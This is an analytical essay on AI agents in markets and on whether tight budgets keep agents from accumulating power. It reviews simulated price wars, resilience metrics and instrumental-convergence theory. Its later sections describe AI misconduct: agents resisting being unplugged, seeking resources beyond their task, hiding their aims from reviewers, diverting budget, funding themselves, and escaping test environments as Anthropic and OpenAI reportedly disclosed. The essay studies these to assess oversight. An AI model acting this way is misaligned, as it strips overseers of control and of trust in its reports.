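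Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models. The reason two models make the same mistake hardly matters to a deployer, though, because the payment goes out whenever the checker shares the agent's error.

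Votes among models are a more practical measure of how much protection a second opinion adds. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer was often outvoted because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Voting did help in the tests of program code that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises, but a vote among five programs by different models achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

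Copies of one model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that rate, a retailer that pays for the same model to check each refund ten times gets the value of fewer than two independent checks.

### When agents trade with each other

Agreement among agents is sometimes useful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped twice, and the price followed it more closely when there were more AI agents. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI agent the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the gap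 between price and value grew to between five and seven times the baseline.

The experiments used three models and only three runs for each setting. In a separate test of seven models, pairs of more capable models traded more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. That partly conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that a shared provider matters, but the test had only 21 pairs. Both studies suggest that deployers can't count on better models to make more varied mistakes.

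Agents can also destabilise a market without any false information. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, had AI agents run five competing firms for 365 simulated days. Each day a firm set its price and bought stock at $1 a unit. Each arriving consumer, from a pool of 50, looked at the prices of a few firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash left the market for good. When consumers compared three firms, the results were:

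| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 |

The firms running on Gemini undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivor then raised its price. GPT-5.4's firms did much the same. Each row covers only 15 firms, five in each of three runs. Model size didn't predict performance across the wider set of 20 models that Karten and colleagues scored.

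Karten and colleagues tried telling some of the firms to price above cost whatever their rivals charged. When each consumer saw only one price, instructing three of the five firms cut bankruptcies to between 13 and 20%. When consumers compared three prices, the firms run by Gemini became stable only if all five were instructed. When consumers compared all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed even with all five instructed. Training worked better. After the researchers trained a small open model in the simulated market, 68% of its untrained rivals survived, compared with none before. They trained it against opponents that never adapted, so it might do worse against agents that learn.

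In a second simulated market, which tested hostile input, one dishonest operator sold bad used cars under several names and replaced each name when its reputation collapsed. When nine of the twelve sellers were fake, they took 10 to 17% of the revenue. Honest trade also suffered, because wary buyers made about 40% fewer bids than when three sellers were fake. In a market with six fake sellers, telling buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation cut the fraudulent share by about 30%.

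The first market also gave firms little chance to build a reserve. The published profit formula deducts 5% of a firm's cash every day, so a firm that sold nothing would use up its starting $500 in about 51 days, compared with 250 without the deduction. With more cash, some firms might have outlasted the price war, or they might have prolonged it. Karten and colleagues didn't test this, so the bankruptcies are better evidence about shared pricing habits than about lean budgets. They also didn't test human firms, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices converged on the competitive level less well in markets of AI agents than in markets of people.

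### Degrading safely and recovering

In several of these cases, safe stops and human help limited the damage. Waymo told Fortune that most passengers completed their trips before the cars returned to depots or pulled over. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) records that police and company staff went to help the stranded passengers. But some of that help came from public workers. In San Francisco, the city supplied part of Waymo's reserve capacity by removing its cars. City officials objected that this was not the city's job, and Waymo agreed that it relied on first responders too much.

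Software agents are often easier to replace than stranded cars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, states that most application developers keep a working backup with another provider. If so, an outage at one provider would stop far fewer agents than the provider's market share suggests. The evidence from Pan and colleagues is less optimistic, because the teams they interviewed often used several models for different jobs and not as spares.

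A firm also needs to know what recovery costs, which success rates don't reveal. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods of controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks, while disturbing the objects, the instructions or the surroundings. It scores three properties:

- Rebound is the extra effort an agent spends getting back on course, relative to the work that remained.
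- Stability is how little its behaviour changes when the instructions or conditions change slightly.
- Graceful extensibility is how gradually its performance declines as the disturbance grows. The score is the strongest disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance stays acceptable.

The results for four of the methods were:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Disturbance tolerated (higher is better) |
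|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded almost equally often, but Reflexion needed 4.8 times as much effort to recover. If a deployer capped the effort per task, Reflexion would probably reach the cap more often and lose some of its successes. InnerMono and AgentEvolver also had similar success rates, but AgentEvolver tolerated only much weaker disturbances. These results come from simulations scored partly by a language model, so the rankings may not hold for real robots.

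Changes that improved one property often worsened another. One change cut the cost of recovery by 43% but lowered task completion in the stress tests from 89% to 82%. Another, designed for severe disturbances, raised completion from 83% to 92% but made recovery 2.7 times as expensive. An agent with the second change can keep working through a severe disturbance only if its deployer has spare budget at the time.

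## Does a tight budget keep an agent from accumulating power on its own?

Spare budget helps an agent get through a disturbance, but it could also help the agent do things nobody asked for. A tight budget may therefore have a benefit, because an agent with no money or computing time to spare would struggle to accumulate power beyond what its task and operators allow. How far this protects people depends on what an agent would need to gain that power and how much of it a tight budget takes away.

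### Why a capable agent might seek resources

The usual argument that agents will accumulate power starts from goals that look harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Even without any desire for power itself, the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, since it can't play while unplugged, and to acquire more computing power, since that would improve its play.

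The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. He called this instrumental convergence. Even a small goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made exactly 32, as long as checking had no downside for it. Bostrom adds that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or that competes with others as capable as itself.

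In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, and in each period the agent chooses an action for every region. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total.

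Consider a region whose state adds nothing to that total. For some agents, this might be the region where people live. Suppose the agent can extract resources there and recover whatever it uses in the process, as when solar panels generate the energy that went into building them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there. For example, suppose an agent scores 80 with its own computing power and 90 if it also uses another department's idle servers. It will use the servers unless its goals give at least 10 points to leaving them alone.

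In a toy version, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If a region it values holds four 0s and a region it doesn't value holds four bits, it destroys the bits in the second region and uses the energy to turn the 0s in the first into 1s. An agent that values both regions still changes both, by turning 0s into 1s or destroying them for energy.

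In the model, agents also trade and cooperate, but only while doing so gains them more than taking by force. A weak agent therefore has good reason to cooperate, but its cooperation doesn't show what it would do if it became strong. The proofs assume an agent that always finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can't tell from their model when an agent with limited computing power would begin to act this way.

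### Useful things that agents don't pursue

A resource can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. He studied ideally rational agents with randomly chosen desires and found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. He did find a bias towards keeping more choices open for later, which can overlap with gaining resources but isn't the same. A later version, *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches the same conclusions.

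Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI is likely to disempower humanity would have to show that many agents would pursue power to that extreme, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't.

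Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. Under several definitions, power is useful for most randomly chosen goals, but we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. The theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so it predicts little about a refund agent on a small budget. If running lean keeps an agent from getting such a chance, the argument doesn't apply to it in its strongest form.

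### What a tight budget takes away

An agent that did try to accumulate power would need spare computing, money, permissions and time when nobody is watching. A tight budget affects them differently:

| What the agent would need | Effect of a tight budget |
|---|---|
| Spare computing | Less of it, because a cap stops long or repeated runs |
| Money | Less in its own budget, but no less in the accounts it can reach |
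| Permissions | No reduction, and perhaps broader access, since restricting it takes staff time |
| Unwatched time | Shorter runs, but fewer people to watch them |

A tight budget protects best against an agent accumulating computing power. By Stakenborg's figures, an agent that runs nonstop for a month costs $12,672, at 80 steps an hour and 22 cents a step. That would raise the monthly bill of a retailer that normally spends $864 a day on tokens by about half. But an extra 5% might go unnoticed, because costs vary widely between runs of the same task, as Bai and colleagues found. That 5% would buy about three days of continuous running a month.

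Economists would call the diverted computing an agency rent, which is what a hired agent gains beyond its basic pay because its employer can't see everything it does. Davidson and a co-author argue that AI agents could gain wealth and influence through such rents. Rents tend to be larger when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when the employer can easily replace the agent. An agent that shuts down after each task also has trouble saving anything. By this reasoning, a refund agent has little opportunity to accumulate power, while a research agent that runs for weeks has more. But economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its employer, so they may not apply to very capable AI.

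Money is harder to limit, because an agent with a small computing budget may work for a rich firm. If the retailer's agent approves 10,000 refunds a day averaging $40, it controls $400,000 a day, more than 400 times its computing bill. The agent may also be one of many. Each refund uses less than nine cents of computing, which is too little for anything ambitious, but the retailer has thousands of runs a day and the model provider has many more. Copies of one model share its tendencies, but they would need a common record or some way to communicate to pool their resources. A deployer could prevent pooling by restricting access to these, whatever the budget.

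Access restrictions also have to work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents left test environments and reached other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

### Would a fragile agent protect its suppliers?

Even an agent with plenty of money would depend on things it doesn't control. Mark Neyer, who had worked on data centre reliability at Google, objected in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022) that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model knows everything, depends on nothing and never wears out. A real AI would run on processors, cables and cooling pumps that break at random, and it would rely on people along global trade routes to make and install replacements. It also wouldn't fully know what it depended on. If it seized a firm's resources without knowing that the firm helped make a part it needed, it could destroy itself by accident.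 Neyer concludes that its safest course may be to look after the people around it.

Backup copies might not remove the danger. Neyer imagines two copies in different data centres, each deciding that the other is damaged and misbehaving. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) uses an economic model to reach a related conclusion. Under some designs, an AI that can improve itself may refrain from developing the ability to gain power, because it would face the same control problem that people face with AI.

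Donald Hobson, one of several people who replied to Neyer, saw a contradiction, because if an exact copy with the same goal is too dangerous to create, people with different goals should be even more dangerous. Hobson also expected a very capable AI to quickly replace human-made chips with something it could make and repair itself.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Neyer had a good argument against an AI suddenly killing everyone, but not against it gradually automating people's work. Automation happens anyway, because people won't always be the cheapest workers. Each job the AI takes over makes it less dependent on people and gives them less say over the future. Ngo added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them well.

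Neyer accepted the distinction and suggested that a warning sign would be a sealed data centre whose machines carry out every repair. He thought that was far off, since getting a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably is very hard. Aaro Salosensaari, another commenter, thought Ngo assumed too easily that an AI could solve such problems, because running a chip factory better than the existing economy does would require an accurate model of much of that economy, and a failed attempt could do great damage.

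An agent that depends on its suppliers has a reason to keep them working, but it could do that by controlling them. The protection this dependence offers also lasts only as long as people are cheaper than machines, and firms under cost pressure are trying to make machines cheaper.

Fragility could also give an agent more reason to build a reserve. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects AI systems to store data redundantly and spread copies of themselves across different places, so that no single loss is a disaster. An agent that stops whenever its budget runs out has more to gain from a buffer than one with plenty to spare. If Gao is right that lean manufacturers hold more cash, they seem to respond to fragility in a similar way.

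The newsvendor rule suggests how large a buffer an agent might choose. In the earlier example, the company holds 26 spare units of computing because each idle one costs it $1. If an agent orders the capacity, the company still pays for idle units, but the agent may not count that cost. If the agent counted each idle unit as costing one cent, it would order 61 spare units, and if it counted no cost at all, the rule would set no limit. Bostrom's paperclip maker similarly keeps checking its paperclips because its goal includes no penalty for further checks.

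However, an agent with a reason to want a buffer may not be able to get one. An agent with a hard spending cap and narrow permissions can't order 61 spare units, and its operators might shut it down if it tried to get around the cap. The danger is greater if the agent has a small budget but broad access, the combination that cost-cutting tends to produce.

### Stakenborg's four conditions

Stakenborg asks what economic conditions would let a dangerous autonomous agent operate, leaving aside deliberate misuse. She names four, all of which must hold at once.

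The agent must work on sufficiently complex tasks, roughly those that would take a person at least one to four weeks. Shorter tasks give it little opportunity to develop its own goals or do things that are hard to reverse.

To accumulate power on its own, an agent must also have enough autonomy. A firm that pays $11,700 for a two-week task expects a particular result, which limits what the agent can do along the way. As with the 40-hour task, splitting this one into separately reviewed parts would make it cheaper and also safer, because less work would go unreviewed at a time. But research, monitoring and strategy are hard to split, so agents that do such work would keep more freedom.

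An agent can accumulate power on its own only if review is weak, as it could be at a firm whose AI checker satisfies clients but misses an agent that only appears to comply.

Finally, the agent must act beyond its intended scope. It might do this by hiding its aims from reviewers, earning its own income, or working for a careless deployer. Stakenborg's model offers some reassurance about hidden aims. In the model, an agent needs 3.1 attempts on average to complete a task twice as long as its time horizon, so a person reviews its work 3.1 times for each success. That number stays constant as agents improve only if deployers lengthen tasks as fast as horizons grow. For a two-week task, it falls from 3.1 at a 40-hour horizon to 1.5 at 160 hours. Reviewers may also see only the finished work, not how the agent produced it.

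A careless deployer would get little for its money at first. Letting an agent with a 40-hour horizon run all year would cost about $346,000 at 50 cents a step, and each month-long plan would have a 16% chance of success.

### An agent that pays for its own computing

A deployer's budget would no longer restrain an agent that earned its own money. Stakenborg models an agent with a 40-hour horizon that sells week-long tasks. With a second AI checking its work, 64% of what it delivers is good. Each delivery costs about $1,000 in computing and sells for $6,000, the cost of having a person do the job. With about nine regular clients, the two AIs would earn $2 million to $3 million a year.

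That income depends on clients paying the human price for work that is wrong more than a third of the time. Other sellers could run the same models and charge less. By Stakenborg's figures, which imply that clients reject half of the bad work, the pair would break even at about $1,200. The pair could therefore survive a good deal of competition, but with much less profit to spend on anything else.

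Starting the business is harder than running it. Stakenborg treats setting it up and finding clients as a plan that would take a person about 160 hours, which gives the agent the same 16% chance of success. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance to 83%. But the agent would need about six attempts on average, costing $17,500 in computing at 22 cents a step, before it earned anything. Diverting 5% of the retailer's token spending would take more than a year to raise that much, so a tight budget is a real obstacle at this stage. Repeated attempts would also help less than calculated, because whatever stopped the first might stop the next.

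Stakenborg regards an established pair as an economic nuisance rather than an existential threat, because most of its long plans would fail. She calculates that working in a group wouldn't help. If ten agents each take a 16-hour part of a 160-hour plan, each has a 69% chance of success, but the chance that all ten succeed is 2.6%.

This result assumes one attempt at each part. If the group could recognise failures and try each part up to three times, its chance of success would be about 75%, compared with 16% for one agent. Stakenborg acknowledges that a chain of short transactions with retries would almost certainly finish, but expects that no single agent would be directing it, which the model doesn't establish. Whether a fleet could carry out a long plan depends on how well its agents can coordinate and check each other.

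Her dates also rest on her projection of time horizons, which the best models have already overtaken. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR reports, the dates move forward by between seven and 19 months, depending partly on whether the best models now stand at 27 hours or 40:

| Chance of completing a month-long plan | Horizon needed | Stakenborg's date | Starting from 27 hours | Starting from 40 hours |
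|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 hours | July 2027 | December 2026 | Already passed |
| 16% | 40 hours | November 2027 | January 2027 | November 2026 |
| 25% | 59 hours | March 2028 | March 2027 | January 2027 |
| 50% | 160 hours | January 2029 | August 2027 | June 2027 |

These dates come from tidy software tasks, and setting up a business is much messier. If agents started from the horizon of about three hours that OpenAI's research tasks suggested and improved at METR's pace, they would reach a 50% chance in August 2028, still several months before Stakenborg's date. A slump in AI investment could slow that pace, while models that learned during a task could reach these levels sooner. If an agent's failure rate declined as steeply as a person's does, a 40-hour horizon would give it a 31% chance of completing a month-long plan.

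### When retrying is cheaper than watching

Budgets work as a safeguard partly because failures are expensive, so deployers watch agents closely and split long tasks into parts. Stakenborg warns that cheap inference makes deployers less likely to do either.

At 22 cents a step, an agent's attempt at a task that would take a person ten hours costs $176 in computing. A two-hour review by someone paid $150 an hour costs $300, or as much as 1.7 attempts. At five cents a step, the same review costs as much as 7.5 attempts. An agent with a 27-hour horizon needs only 1.4 attempts on average, so a manager who can test the final result automatically has little reason to pay for the review, and the agent then does ten hours' worth of work unsupervised.

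A test of the final result can miss what an agent did along the way, such as changing other files or connecting to other systems. Stakenborg estimates that roughly 5% of ten-hour runs have side effects that such tests miss, though she gives no data for this. If she is right, a firm with 1,000 such runs a day would have about 50 of these. Most would probably be accidents rather than attempts to gain power, but the tests could miss those attempts too.

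Cost pressure cuts an agent's spare money, but it also removes the people who might notice what the agent does. That weakens the case for leanness more than the other objections do. The effect should be strongest in coding, where automatic tests are common and agents often have access to a company's systems.

### Can power accumulate without an agent seeking it?

Resources could also gather in automated firms, even if every agent in them were lean. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that hand their management to AI because automated companies make deals faster. They increasingly trade with each other, until firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the company's course. These meetings slow the company down,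 so boards give them up, though each wishes the others would keep theirs. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines don't.

The meetings in this story are a form of human review, and boards cut them for the same reason a retailer cuts its reviewers. No agent needs a large budget of its own, because the firm reinvests whatever it earns.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubts that this could happen if the systems did what their owners wanted. Competition would make firms produce and invest efficiently, but shareholders would still own the proceeds and could spend them on what people need. A loyal chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading. Christiano would expect any serious harm to come from AI systems that didn't share their owners' goals, or from war and insecure property rights. He thinks firms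 could preserve human values with very little loss of growth.

Critch replies that the disadvantage might not be small while automation is spreading quickly, and that boards might accept a slight loss of control many times over. The disagreement is partly about how such small losses compound. Suppose one firm reinvests all its profit and grows by 10% a year, while another pays out a twentieth of its profit and grows by 9.5%. After 20 years the second firm is 9% smaller, which is unlikely to put it out of business, but after a century it is 37% smaller. Control can erode in the same way. If each of 50 successive delegations preserved 99% of what the owners intended, about 60% would remain.

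Both sets of figures are invented, and no direct evidence supports the production web scenario. Still, the scenario describes a kind of accumulation that a cap on each agent's spending would not prevent. Critch proposes that companies agree to limit the competition that makes them give up control, which no company can do alone.

### Can developers build in limited effort?

Developers might try to make agents that don't push hard towards any goal. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is difficult in a very capable system. A lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might do so. Similarly, an AI that wanted to finish its task with little effort could build another AI without the same restraint. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see the same problem with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea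 of accepting any plan that is good enough, because building a powerful helper may also be good enough.

Developers could penalise an AI in training for doing more than a task requires. The supplement predicts that this would produce only a superficial habit, which would disappear as the system became more capable. This prediction concerns systems far more capable than today's, and the supplement reports no experiment that tests it.

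It also predicts that companies won't try, because a lazy AI is less profitable. The shopping experiments by Li and colleagues fit that view. When GPT-5.6-Sol stopped searching after the first page of results, they treated this as a fault and wrote software that largely corrected it. A deployer would want the same correction, since an agent that gives up early has to try again or leave the job to a person.

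Cost pressure therefore rewards agents that finish their tasks with fewer tokens, not agents with limited goals. A low reasoning setting makes a model compute less but doesn't change its goal. Omohundro lists efficiency among the drives because it lets a system achieve more with the same resources.

A spending cap also restricts an agent less as prices fall. A cap of $2,880 a month pays for about a week of continuous running at 22 cents a step, and for the whole month at 5 cents. Cheaper computing doesn't loosen limits on running time and permissions, although a more efficient agent can still do more within them.
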